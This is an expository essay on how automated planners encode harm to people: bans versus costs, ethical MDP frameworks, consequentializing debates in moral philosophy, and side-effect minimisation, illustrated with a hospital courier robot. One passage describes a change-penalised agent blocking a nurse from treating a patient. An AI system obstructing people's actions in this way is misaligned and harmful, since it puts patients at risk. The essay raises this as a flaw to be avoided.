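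For the courier, this limits the risk to each patient instead of the risk that anyone is injured. Patients 1 and 2 each face a risk of 0.03, so the robot may take both short corridors. But if 200 patients each face that risk, about six will be injured, even though no individual's limit is exceeded. If the same patient stands in both corridors, the risk to that patient is 0.0591, so two acts that are acceptable separately are again unacceptable together.

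A planner can also escape the conflict by judging whole plans. With a limit on each errand, the robot may take the second short corridor only if it did not take the first. The premise about pairs of acts then doesn't apply, because it requires each act to be permissible whether or not the robot performs the other. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as one plan, much as the donor had to decide whether there was one gift or two.

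Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a procedure called Filtered Maximization. It assigns a "duty value" to outcomes, discards acts whose expected duty value is too low, and chooses the act with the highest expected value among the rest. Suppose an injury has a duty value of −1 and the filter discards anything below −0.05. If the whole journey counts as one act, the filter discards short-short, which has an expected duty value of −0.06. If each leg counts as a separate act, both short corridors pass, because each has an expected duty value of −0.03.

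### Ethically compliant systems

Filtering out unacceptable options before optimising is also how Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, build what they call ethically compliant autonomous systems. One model describes the task, and a separate "ethical context" holds the information needed to judge behaviour. A moral principle ρ labels every policy as moral or immoral, and the planner solves

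$$\text{maximise } V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi)$$

where *V* is the expected value of carrying out the task. If no policy satisfies the principle, the system is "unrealizable", and the developers should reconsider the task or the ethical context.

The framework also measures how much value is lost by complying. This measure, the price of morality, is the largest difference in value, over all states, between the best policy and the best moral policy. With a ban on short corridors, the courier's ordinary cost rises by 14 from the pharmacy and by 7 from the lobby, so the price is 14. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed and colleagues (2021) say they chose the maximum over the mean or median because an average could hide a state in which compliance greatly raises the cost.

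Svegliato and colleagues test three simplified moral theories on a self-driving car in a simulated city. The car turns onto a road, finds light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 or heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2, and then chooses to drive 10 mph below the speed limit, at it, or 10 mph above it.

Under this version of divine command theory, the car must have no chance of entering a forbidden state. Some policies can still meet this requirement because the forbidden states are ways of driving. "Hazardous" states are those at high speed, and "inconsiderate" ones are those at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. The car enters them only by choosing its speed, so it can always avoid them. A hospital could likewise forbid the robot to enter an occupied short corridor, and a one-in-a-million risk in the long corridor would no longer leave it without a plan. The designer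 then decides which risks are acceptable by choosing which states to forbid, and the planner does not weigh the remaining risks.

In the theory of prima facie duties, duties can conflict and none is absolute. The version based on this theory gives each neglected duty a penalty and requires that the expected total penalty not exceed a tolerance. The version based on virtue ethics allows only actions that appear in example journeys by a moral exemplar. The table shows the price of morality on three routes, as a percentage of the value of the best policy without ethics.

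| Moral theory and setting | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command, hazardous states forbidden | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command, inconsiderate states forbidden too | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue, cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue, also avoiding highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

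Two theories produce identical figures because the cautious examples and the longer list of forbidden states allow the same speeds. On route 2, the strictest version of virtue ethics nearly doubles the cost of the journey. Developers can see such figures before deployment, whereas a single objective that combines time and ethics doesn't show them separately.

A tolerance on expected penalties can also lead to random choices. Suppose an injury has a penalty of 1, the tolerance is 0.05, and the courier takes the short corridor on the two legs with probabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂. The planner minimises 18 − 7*x*₁ − 7*x*₂ subject to 0.03*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ ≤ 0.05. In one solution, the courier always takes the first short corridor and takes the second two times out of three, at an expected ordinary cost of about 6.33. Similarly, when the tolerance is 9, the car drives fast on its first road with some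 probability when pedestrian traffic is light. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* excludes such policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

To compare constraints with changes to the reward function, Svegliato and colleagues asked seven planning and robotics experts to program the car both ways, in random order. The car was allowed at most one lesser violation in expectation, such as driving fast in light pedestrian traffic, and was never allowed to drive fast in heavy traffic. All the policies made by setting duties and a tolerance were optimal and met these requirements, while most of those made by changing the reward function were either too aggressive or slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the constraint and 45 with the reward function.

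The result fits the courier example, but the task favours the constraint. A requirement of "at most once in expectation" can be used directly as a tolerance, while a penalty has to be adjusted by trial to approximate it. For the courier, a policy with exactly 0.05 expected injuries is optimal only at a penalty of 7/0.03, or about 233.3, where every other policy is also optimal. An instruction that an injury is worth 1,000 minutes would have suited the reward function better. The group was also small, and the researchers were testing their own method.

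Their earlier paper, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), has an example much like the courier. A robot crossing a library has a small chance of slipping sideways at each step. It takes a longer path because it has duties to be quiet and to keep its distance from people, and the price of morality is 12.7, or 15.2%.

### Counting harm and repair separately

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, attach moral values to transitions. The designer lists positive values, such as honesty, and negative ones, such as greed, and marks whether each transition promotes or demotes them. The agent keeps four separate counts, for good caused, harm caused, good undone and harm repaired. It first minimises

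$$\text{harm caused} - \text{harm repaired} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{harm repaired}$$

where each term is an expected total and ε lies between 0 and 1. Among the policies that tie, it chooses the one that does the most good. A plain subtraction would rate a policy that causes harm and repairs it as highly as one that causes none. The ε term leaves a small charge for every repaired harm.

The paper illustrates this with three policies:

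| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 + ε |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The agent prefers blue, then green, then red, although red does the most good. For the courier with the `treat` action, injuring and treating both patients scores 2ε, so the robot takes the long corridors. The size of ε still matters when harm is unavoidable. At ε = 0.05, injuring and treating ten people scores 0.5, which is better than the score of 1 for injuring one person who cannot be treated.

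Because the model minimises expected total harm first, it always returns a policy, whereas a strict bar may not. But it also ranks any reduction in expected harm, however small, above any amount of good, which is the kind of zero tolerance that Huemer criticises. The model counts all negative values equally, and it counts a delay only if the designer lists it as a moral value. The paper presents the model and this example but no experiments.

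### Judging a policy by its possible outcomes

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* lets a designer include several moral theories and rank them, with ties where people disagree. When equally ranked theories conflict, the planner uses a test based on "hypothetical retrospection", a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It goes through every possible outcome of a policy and evaluates the decision in hindsight. An outcome counts against the policy if, under one of the theories, another policy has a better possible outcome and also looked better in advance.

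In the paper's introductory example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it can later regret the missed chance to save lives, but if it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because the risk was reasonable at the time.

In the main example, Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so he survives with probability 0.16. If he steals the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

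With each death worth −10, stealing has an expected value of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4, so a utilitarian theory favours stealing. The theory that forbids any chance of breaking the law favours waiting. If the designer ranks one theory higher, that theory determines the choice.

If the theories rank equally, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that count against each policy, a total called non-acceptability. Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits, and only the outcomes in which he dies count against waiting, so its non-acceptability is 0.84. Every outcome of stealing counts against it, because each involves a theft that waiting would have avoided, so the published version of *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* gives stealing a non-acceptability of 1.0. The planner chooses the policy with the lower total, so Hal waits.

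The experiments use a longer version with 286 combinations of state and time. Hal's delivery is 200 minutes away, and he may get caught on the way to Carla's house. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying and Carla has a 0.1 chance. When Hal's and Carla's well-being rank equally, the chosen policy is to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. The policy is the same if Hal's life ranks first. If Carla's ranks first, Hal must stay at home, because no risk to her is acceptable.

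Adding the rule against stealing at equal rank raises the figure to 0.237, but stealing is still the best policy. Waiting is now almost certain to kill Hal, and he often fails to get the insulin, so fewer outcomes break the rule than in the shorter version. Replacing the ban with a rule that permits stealing with compensation lowers the figure to 0.147, and Hal leaves Carla the larger of two sums. Carla's life also ranked below Hal's in that run, so the improvement may not come from the compensation alone.

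The planner can also handle ordinary goals and costs. It discards policies whose expected cost exceeds a budget, then chooses those with the lowest non-acceptability and breaks ties by cost. Suppose the courier robot has a budget of 12, each short corridor carries a risk of 0.03, and expected injuries is the only moral theory. Taking two long corridors exceeds the budget, and taking two short ones leads to more expected injuries than taking one, so the robot takes one short corridor.

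Unlike an ethically compliant system, this planner returns the least objectionable policy when every policy violates some theory. Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the test compares the outcomes of every remaining policy, and the number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with policy length. The paper recommends the current algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

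## Whether the encoding commits the agent to a moral theory

It is tempting to see the choice between banning harm and pricing it as a choice between two families of moral theory. Duty-based theories, which philosophers call deontological, hold that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to a better result. Outcome-based theories, which they call consequentialist, judge an act by its results. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers on ethics and computing and found that machines mostly choose actions in one of three ways: by checking them against rules, by evaluating their consequences or by developing virtues. A ban on harm looks like a rule, and a cost looks like an evaluation of consequences, which suggests the following argument:

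1. A ban rejects every harmful plan, whatever the plan would save.
2. Refusing to trade a wrong act for a better result is what makes a theory duty-based.
3. A price allows a large enough saving to outweigh the harm.
4. Weighing harm against benefit is what makes a theory outcome-based.
5. So a designer who bans harm has chosen a duty-based theory, and a designer who prices it has chosen an outcome-based one.

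The claims about planners are correct, but the claims about moral theory are too simple. Woodgate and Ajmeri also found that much of the research mentions deontology or consequentialism without specifying a version, and versions differ on whose harmful acts an agent should care about.

### Nozick's side constraints

*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) explains a distinction that the philosopher Robert Nozick drew in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An outcome-based theorist who cares about rights can treat every violation as a bad result and try to keep the number low, which Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights". He objects that rights are side constraints, meaning limits on what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations. In Brown's example, someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. Minimising violations requires you to kill, but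 a side constraint forbids it.

Nozick's reason concerns the person you would kill. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he holds that people give their lives meaning by shaping them to an overall plan, and that side constraints protect their capacity to do so. On this view, anyone who recognises that other people have this capacity may not use them as means to someone else's ends.

Both views treat a violation as serious, and neither is about saving minutes. They differ on whether an agent must avoid committing violations itself or must keep their total number down.

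### Injuring one to save five

Suppose the hospital has closed both short corridors, so the delivery always costs 18. A loaded cart has broken loose on a ramp and will hit five patients. The robot can stop it by ramming a sixth patient's wheelchair into its path, which costs 1 and injures that patient. The robot can deliver the medicine either way. The table uses a price and a penalty of 8.

| Encoding | Total if the robot leaves the cart alone | Total if the robot rams the wheelchair | Result |
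|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the action | 18 | rejected | five injured |
| Price per harmful act | 18 | 27 | five injured |
| Goal: nobody injured at the end | rejected | rejected | no plan |
| Penalty for each injured patient | 58 | 27 | one injured |

If harm is recorded on the action, the robot leaves the cart alone under a ban or any penalty, even a penalty of zero, because ramming the wheelchair adds to the plan's cost and the total doesn't include the five injuries it prevents. If harm is recorded in the final state, a ban rules out every plan, because somebody is injured whatever the robot does. With a penalty of *W* per injury instead, the robot injures the one patient when 1 + *W* is less than 5*W*, which is true for any *W* above 0.25.

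Moving the record from the action to the state therefore changes the result under both the ban and the price. Replacing the ban with a price changes the result only if the record is in the state. By the argument above, a price per act is outcome-based, yet here it gives the same verdict as a side constraint. The goal that nobody is injured allows no harm in exchange for any benefit, but it rules out leaving the cart alone, which a side constraint always permits.

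A robot with a fixed penalty per act is not a good model of a duty-based agent either. At *w* = 8 and with the short corridors open, it would injure a patient to save 9 minutes but not to spare five other patients. Few defenders of either kind of theory would want this combination. Its restraint also depends on whether it can still deliver the medicine. If the crash would block the ward door, the robot would ram the wheelchair to make the delivery, however high the penalty, and the five patients would be spared only as a side effect.

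"In the state" needs some care, because a state can also include a fact such as `injured-by-robot`, which only the robot's actions make true. A penalty on that fact gives the same verdict as a price on the action. What matters is whose harmful acts the record covers. To test Nozick's distinction exactly, the example also needs a wrongdoer, since a loose cart violates nobody's rights. Suppose a porter is about to attack the five patients, and ramming the wheelchair would stop him. The robot tries to minimise one of three counts:

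| What the robot minimises | Loose cart | Porter's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries it causes itself | does nothing | does nothing |
| Injuries that any person or robot causes | does nothing | rams the wheelchair |
| All injuries | rams the wheelchair | rams the wheelchair |

All three counts are costs, so an ordinary planner can use any of them. The first behaves like a side constraint in these two cases, and the second is close to the utilitarianism of rights.

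### Bans that their designers call consequentialist

Lindner and colleagues describe their do-no-harm principles as consequentialist, although these principles forbid harm instead of weighing it.

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, build a STRIPS planner that they describe as consequentialist. It works entirely by discarding every action that makes an unacceptable fact true. The agent sets a minimum level for each of its values, and a fact is unacceptable if it scores below the minimum on any of them. In one example, the agent requires 1 on one value and 2 on another. A fact that scores 2 and 1 fails, because its high score on the first value does not make up for its low score on the second.

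Wyner and colleagues call this approach consequentialist because it judges the facts that actions bring about, and satisficing because results have to be good enough but not the best possible. If a hospital used this planner with injuries marked as unacceptable and the delivery as the only goal, the robot would not ram the wheelchair, and the cart would hit five people. The filter checks only what the agent's own actions add to the state, so it doesn't remove bad facts that are already there or that outside events cause. Wyner and colleagues also describe a stricter version in which an action must remove any unacceptable fact among its preconditions.

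### Rewriting duties as rankings

Some philosophers think the two families of theory are less distinct than they look, because a duty can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes, which they call consequentializing. Brown quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe for doing this, which is to build whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory into the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence in the rewritten version. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise gets a "lexically prior negative weight", which is the lexicographic ranking described earlier.

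*Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes the appeal of ranking the worlds an agent could bring about and then directing the agent to the highest. This approach suits planners well because an optimal planner similarly chooses a plan with the lowest total cost.

A ranking of outcomes that is the same for everyone cannot reproduce a side constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Common-sense morality forbids this, even though two broken promises are worse than one. Douglas Portmore and others therefore give each agent its own ranking. Abe ranks the outcome in which he breaks his promise below the one in which Bert and Carl break theirs, because he has a special responsibility for his own acts. The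 robot's penalty for its own collisions produces a ranking of this kind, and a second robot would have a different one.

Brown argues that rewriting cannot succeed for every theory. He represents a moral theory as a function *R* that takes an agent *i* and a finite set *A* of possible outcomes and returns the permitted ones, *R*ᵢ(*A*). A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes for which the permitted options are always those at the top. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

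- Agent neutrality: *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*) for any two agents *i* and *j*.
- No moral dilemmas: *R*ᵢ(*A*) is never empty.
- Dominance: if *x* is permitted and *y* is not in one situation, then *y* is not permitted in any situation where *x* is available.

A side constraint violates agent neutrality because it tells Abe to avoid breaking his own promises and Bert to avoid breaking his. Brown considers a single ranking of outcome-agent pairs, but many such rankings fit a theory with this kind of constraint equally well, since nothing determines how an outcome for Abe compares with an outcome for Bert. In his view, such a theory gives each agent something different to maximise, so there is no single good. This matters less to a hospital, which can install a separate cost function in each robot.

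An absolute ban that can rule out every option violates the second condition, as the goal "nobody is injured" does in the cart example. Wyner and colleagues' filter also violates it if every available action adds an unacceptable fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier concedes that rewriting cannot accommodate such dilemmas and replies that any theory containing them is implausible. Martin Peterson instead proposes a circular ranking, in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option is outranked by another. A planner that adds up numbers cannot represent this ranking, because if A scores better than B and B better than C, A must also score better than C.

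Dominance rules out satisficing theories that compare options with the best one available. Suppose an option is permitted if it has at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. An option worth 80 is then forbidden when the alternatives are worth 100 and 120, but permitted when they are worth 100 and 60. A planner that may return any plan within 1.2 times the optimal cost behaves the same way. If the only plans cost 18 and 20, the limit is 21.6 and both are acceptable. Adding a plan that costs 16 lowers the limit to 19.2 and excludes the plan that costs 20.

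### Where a large price stops matching a ban

The proof that a high enough cost reproduces a lexicographic ranking sets that cost for one task at a time. If the task has a harmless plan, the cost also selects the same plan as a ban that permits the same acts. The proof resembles a formal version of Dreier's recipe for rewriting a moral theory, but the recipe requires one ranking that gives the theory's verdicts in every possible situation.

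A finite penalty makes harm equivalent to some amount of extra travel, so however large the penalty is, the robot will injure someone to avoid a long enough detour. A lexicographic ranking puts avoiding harm ahead of saving any amount of travel, which is why Dreier's recipe uses one for absolute bans.

As in the closed-corridor example, a cost and a ban give different results when no harmless plan exists. S. Andrew Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes an absolute ban on lying as, roughly, an infinite disvalue that each agent assigns to her own lies. An infinite disvalue avoids the problem with long detours. However, like an infinite cost on injuries, it makes one lie as bad as two, so an agent that has to lie may do either, while the ban forbids both.

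A penalty per injury also differs from a side constraint in how it handles timing. Suppose the robot must make the delivery, and one route injures one patient on the first leg while the other injures five on the second. With a penalty per injury, the robot takes the first route. It minimizes the total number of injuries it causes, which is what Nozick objected to, though here the total covers only one agent. A side constraint applied to each act as it came up would forbid the first injury even if the robot were going to cause five later. To reproduce that, the ranking would have to give the present act more weight than future ones, which is why Schroeder's version of the project allows value to depend on the time as well as the agent. The courier's planner doesn't do this, because it adds the same penalty at every step.

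### What rewriting might lose

Dreier holds that if a rewritten theory gives the same verdicts as the original in every possible case, the two are one theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Others object that the rewritten theory gives the wrong explanation for those verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Christopher Howard, in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural explanation of why you must refuse is that the sixth person is not a mere tool. Howard argues that in the rewritten theory, you refuse because you should prefer outcomes in which your own hands are clean, which makes the reason about you rather than the sixth person.

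Defenders of Portmore's view can reply that the preference is only a middle step. You owe the sixth person respect, so you should prefer not to use them as a tool, and so the outcome in which you use them ranks lower. This answers the charge of self-indulgence, but it leaves open whether the ranking explains anything. Critics going back to E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross say that an outcome containing a broken promise is bad only because breaking the promise was wrong.

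Other philosophers rewrite theories for convenience and accept that the result may obscure the explanation. Seth Lazar, for example, rewrites his duty-based theory to apply decision theory to cases with imperfect information. A designer does much the same when they enter a duty as a large action cost because the planner accepts only costs.

Dreier's position can support the view that an encoding commits the robot to a moral theory. The robot has no reasons beyond its model, goal and costs. If a moral theory is a set of verdicts, choosing an encoding determines the robot's theory, including its verdicts on cases the designer never considered. The five-step argument would then be wrong only about which theory goes with which encoding.

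The best reply uses Brown's distinction between a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which an agent follows when choosing. An outcome-based theorist may tell agents to follow simple rules, just as someone who wants to fall asleep does better not to aim at it directly. One hospital could ban collisions purely because it expects a robot that calculates exceptions to make harmful mistakes, while another could ban them because patients have rights, and both hospitals' robots would run the same file.

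The reply is right that we can't infer a designer's moral theory from the code. The robot reaches the same verdicts whichever theory the designer holds, so people who care only about what the robot does can ignore the difference until someone revises the file. If better sensors then made the calculations reliable, the first hospital would have a reason to lift the ban and the second would not.

### Duties that yield when enough is at stake

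Many people hold a threshold view, which falls between the two families. They think it is wrong to injure one person to save five but may be right to injure one to save a million. Nozick may have left room for this view. Boaheng and Cooper, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarian?*, point to a footnote in his book that they read as permitting people to violate rights in cases of "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter in a collection on the book, argues that his discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". If so, the separateness of persons may show that rights should not be traded off freely without showing that they always take priority.

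A designer can encode such a view by recording harm twice. Each injured person counts 1, whoever caused the injury, and each injury that the robot causes counts 5 more. The planner minimises this harm score first and ordinary cost second, so no amount of time saved can justify an injury. Ramming the wheelchair scores 6 and leaving the cart alone scores 5, so the robot does nothing. With six people in the cart's path the scores tie, and the robot still does nothing because ramming has an ordinary cost of 1. With seven, it rams the wheelchair. The extra 5 works like Richens and colleagues' λ, except that here harm can be weighed only against other harm.

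Some defenders of thresholds will say that this is still weighing, because the duty has an exchange rate from the start, and they want it to be absolute up to a point. A designer can express this with a precondition that allows the robot to ram a wheelchair only if at least 100 people are in danger, plus a penalty for each injured person. The robot then refuses to injure one person to save 99. At 100 only the penalty remains, so the robot would injure 99 people to save 100 if that were the only way to save them. Keeping the surcharge of 5 above the threshold lowers that limit to 16, but the hundredth person in danger still raises the number the robot may injure from none to 16.

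The absolutist can object more deeply that a person's capacity to shape a life does not shrink as the number of people in danger grows. If that capacity makes it wrong to use someone to save 99 people, it is hard to see why it would not also be wrong to use them to save 100. The threshold theorist can answer that an absolutist must let any catastrophe happen rather than injure one person, and that this is a worse fault than relying on a number that is hard to defend.

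## When the model of harm is incomplete or wrong

The comparisons so far assume that the designer knows which actions injure people and records this correctly. If nobody records that the short corridor injures the patient standing in it, no encoding helps. A designer who doesn't know about the injury gives it no cost. The file can still contain a ban on injuries, but no action in the model makes `injured` true, so every plan satisfies the ban and the robot takes both short corridors at a total cost of 4.

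### New actions

The encodings can produce different plans when someone later extends the model. Suppose a colleague adds an action for towing linen trolleys, which also moves the robot through the short corridor, at a cost of 3, and hits the patient there. The table gives the optimal plan if the designer had banned injuries in every state, and if the designer had instead set a cost of 8 on the original short-corridor action.

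| Effects the colleague lists for towing | Ban on injuries | Price on the short corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The robot moves and the patient is injured | long, long (18), nobody hurt | tow, tow (6), two hurt |
| The robot moves | tow, tow (6), two hurt | tow, tow (6), two hurt |

The ban covers towing as soon as the colleague lists the injury as an effect of that action. The original penalty is attached to a different action, so the colleague has to know that it exists and add it to towing as well. Deleting the short-corridor action would not cover towing either. A penalty of 8 for each injured patient would work as well as the ban, because towing past a patient would then cost 11, compared with 9 for the long corridor. Both work because the state records the harm.

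The second row shows what the colleague still has to do. Weld and Etzioni require each action description to list every change the action makes. They exclude general rules, such as "anyone the robot hits is injured", because working out their indirect consequences is itself a hard problem. With such a rule, the colleague would only need to record that towing hits somebody. Either way, to encode the harm as a fact the colleague has to know what towing does, which an engineer usually knows, whereas to set a cost the colleague has to decide how bad the harm is, which may not be an engineer's decision to make.

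### Which mistakes come to light

A ban that is too broad can leave no plan at all. If the designer forbids the robot to enter any corridor with a person in it, and nurses walk through the long corridors, the planner finds no way to deliver the medicine. Staff then look for the cause before the robot has moved. If harm is instead given a cost that is too low, the planner still returns a plan. At a cost of 5, it returns short-short, a valid and optimal plan with a total cost of 14, and staff discover the mistake when the robot knocks somebody over.

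This advantage covers fewer cases than it seems to. If the long corridors are empty and the people in the short ones always step aside, the same broad ban costs the hospital 14 units on every errand, and nothing in the planner's output looks wrong. The output also gives no sign of the error when a ban is too narrow or a penalty for harm is too low. If the ban names only patient 1, the robot takes the long corridor and then the short one, at a cost of 11, and injures patient 2.

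Correctly protecting against one harm can also cause another. Suppose the robot can reach the lobby through a sterile store at a cost of 4, contaminating the supplies, and the designer has not thought to protect them. Without any protection for patients, the robot ignores the store, because the short corridor costs 2. With a ban on injuries, it goes through the store and then takes the long corridor, at a total cost of 13. A penalty above 7 for each injury gives the same plan. With a penalty between 2 and 7, the robot goes through the store and then takes the short corridor, so it both contaminates the supplies and injures patient 2. An optimal planner chooses the cheapest plan under the designer's bans and penalties, and a harm the designer left out adds nothing to a plan's cost.

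### Minimising change

One response is to protect everything the goal does not mention, an idea Klassen and colleagues define precisely for STRIPS. A plan has a side effect on a fact if the fact starts false, ends true and is not part of the goal, or if it starts true and ends false. A "fluent-preserving" plan is one with the fewest such side effects (a fluent is a fact that can change).

Every courier plan has at least one side effect, because the robot is no longer in the pharmacy. Each injury adds another, so a plan with two long corridors has one side effect, a plan with one short corridor has two, and a plan with two short corridors has three. The robot takes the long corridors even though nobody has labelled injuries as bad, and it also avoids the sterile store if the model records contamination.

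Klassen and colleagues compute such plans by turning the starting value of every fact outside the goal into a soft goal. They then apply Keyder and Geffner's translation, with a cost of 1 for each changed fact and 0 for each ordinary action. A short plan and a long one therefore have the same cost if they change the same facts.

Counting all changes equally goes wrong when many of them are harmless. Suppose the robot leaves two fire doors open in each long corridor and cannot close them. Long-long now has five side effects and short-short still has three, so the robot chooses short-short and injures both patients. Klassen and colleagues allow heavier weights for worse changes, but a designer who can assign those weights already knows which changes are harmful, and the method was supposed to replace that knowledge.

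The count also includes improvements. If patient 1 is injured before the robot sets out, treating the injury changes a fact that the goal does not mention, so the robot leaves the patient untreated. Outside events make this worse. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith repeat a warning from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state will resist changes made by nature and other people. If a nurse were on her way to treat patient 1, the robot would have a reason to block the corridor. Klassen and McIlraith note that this flaw is easy to miss in classical planning because the standard model has no outside events.

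Klassen and McIlraith also propose an objective for changes that a plan makes and later reverses, such as when an agent leaves the house door open during a shopping trip and closes it on returning. The planner adds up the differences from the initial state after every action, instead of comparing only the final state with it. If only injuries are counted in the courier example, two collisions followed by two treatments give 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4. Treating each patient straight after the collision gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, and long-long gives 0. Prompt treatment lowers the sum, but every injury still adds to it. Neither a cost per action nor a condition on the final state achieves both. They leave computing such plans to future work.

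### Protecting what other agents can do

A more selective approach asks whether a change gets in anyone's way. Klassen and colleagues say that a plan has a goal side effect on an agent if the agent could reach some goal by its own actions before the plan and can no longer do so afterwards. The designer supplies a set *H* of possible goals, each paired with the agent that might pursue it, and a weight *w* for each pair. The planner minimises

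$$\sum_{(G', i) \in H} w(G', i) \cdot [\,G' \text{ is out of agent } i\text{'s reach after the plan}\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weights can express how important each goal is. If they are instead the probabilities that each pair comes next, the plan maximises the chance that the next agent can still do what it wants.

In the compiled problem, the planner first reaches the robot's own goal and copies the resulting state. It then tries to reach each goal in *H* from that state with the relevant agent's actions, returning to the copied state between attempts, and takes a penalty equal to the weight of each goal it gives up. A stricter variant also protects the plans that other agents intend to follow. In the paper's example of the truck that leaks oil, cleaning up may leave the raccoon a path to the fountain, but not the one it meant to take.

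Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on twelve small problems, all with weights of 1. The table covers four of them. Two others repeat the problem in the last row with irrelevant objects added, and no method blocked any goal in the remaining six.

| Problem | Goals in *H* | Facts changed: ordinary / fluent-preserving | Goals blocked: ordinary | Goals blocked: fluent-preserving | Goals blocked: goal-preserving |
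|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and wildlife | 3 | 17 / 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor tiles, a | 2 | 6 / 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor tiles, c | 4 | 5 / 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage, c | 4 | 14 / 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Changing fewer facts did not reliably help others. In the wildlife problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed four fewer facts but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In the first floor-tile problem, the fluent-preserving plan blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left open. The goal-preserving plans did at least as well as the other plans on every problem, which is expected because they minimise the quantity in the last three columns.

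Goal-preserving planning also took much longer, between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. The added computing time for a richer model is a particular worry because these methods can protect only what the model describes. When Klassen and colleagues added one irrelevant copy of each object in the storage problem, and then a second, the time to prepare the fluent-preserving version rose from 0.9 seconds to 10.2 and then 49.8.

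Even with a rich model, blocked goals are an imperfect stand-in for harm. If walking to the canteen requires being uninjured, knocking patient 1 over blocks that goal, so the robot avoids it. But a patient who can bandage the wound and then walk has lost no goal, so the method ignores the pain. The method also gives no protection to a patient who was already too ill to reach any goal in *H*. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that a robot preserving the goals in its set may disrupt goals outside it.

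### Asking for reasons

People can also find mistakes in the model by questioning a plan. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that answers questions of the form "why this plan and not that one?" In its example, from the film *Robot & Frank*, a care robot is trying to get the elderly Frank to exercise. It can beg him or lie that its owners will scrap it if his health fails. A moderator who dislikes the lie suggests begging. The system adds the suggestion to the planning problem as a constraint, finds a new plan and checks both plans against a moral principle. The formal reasons are Bad(lying to Frank) for the first plan and ¬Bad(begging Frank) for the second, and the system turns them into a sentence comparing the two.

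A plan can be impermissible for several reasons at once. Krarup and colleagues (2022) distinguish sufficient reasons from necessary ones. If a rule forbids bad actions and the courier takes two short corridors, either collision is sufficient to make the plan impermissible. The necessary reason includes both collisions, because the plan becomes permissible only if the courier avoids both. When no plan can satisfy both the user's suggestion and the principle, the system plans again without the principle and reports the harm that caused the conflict. For the courier with the closed corridor, it would report the injury to patient 2 instead of only "no plan".

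Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations on people recruited online. Each participant read about the runaway tram with the lever, a robot's verdict and its reason. The reason followed one of three principles (deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm), and half of the versions also gave the verdict on the alternative. Participants then set aside their own opinion and rated how likely the robot was to reach each possible verdict in the footbridge case. The analysis included the 245 of 300 participants who took between 3 and 30 minutes.

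The predictions depended strongly on the principle. Participants who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man than did participants who had read either of the other reasons. Mentioning the alternative made no statistically significant difference, though two comparisons came close (p = 0.07 and p = 0.065). The study used one pair of dilemmas and had no group that saw a verdict without a reason. It supports the claim that people can infer a simple principle from a single sentence, but no participant had to find an error in a robot's model.

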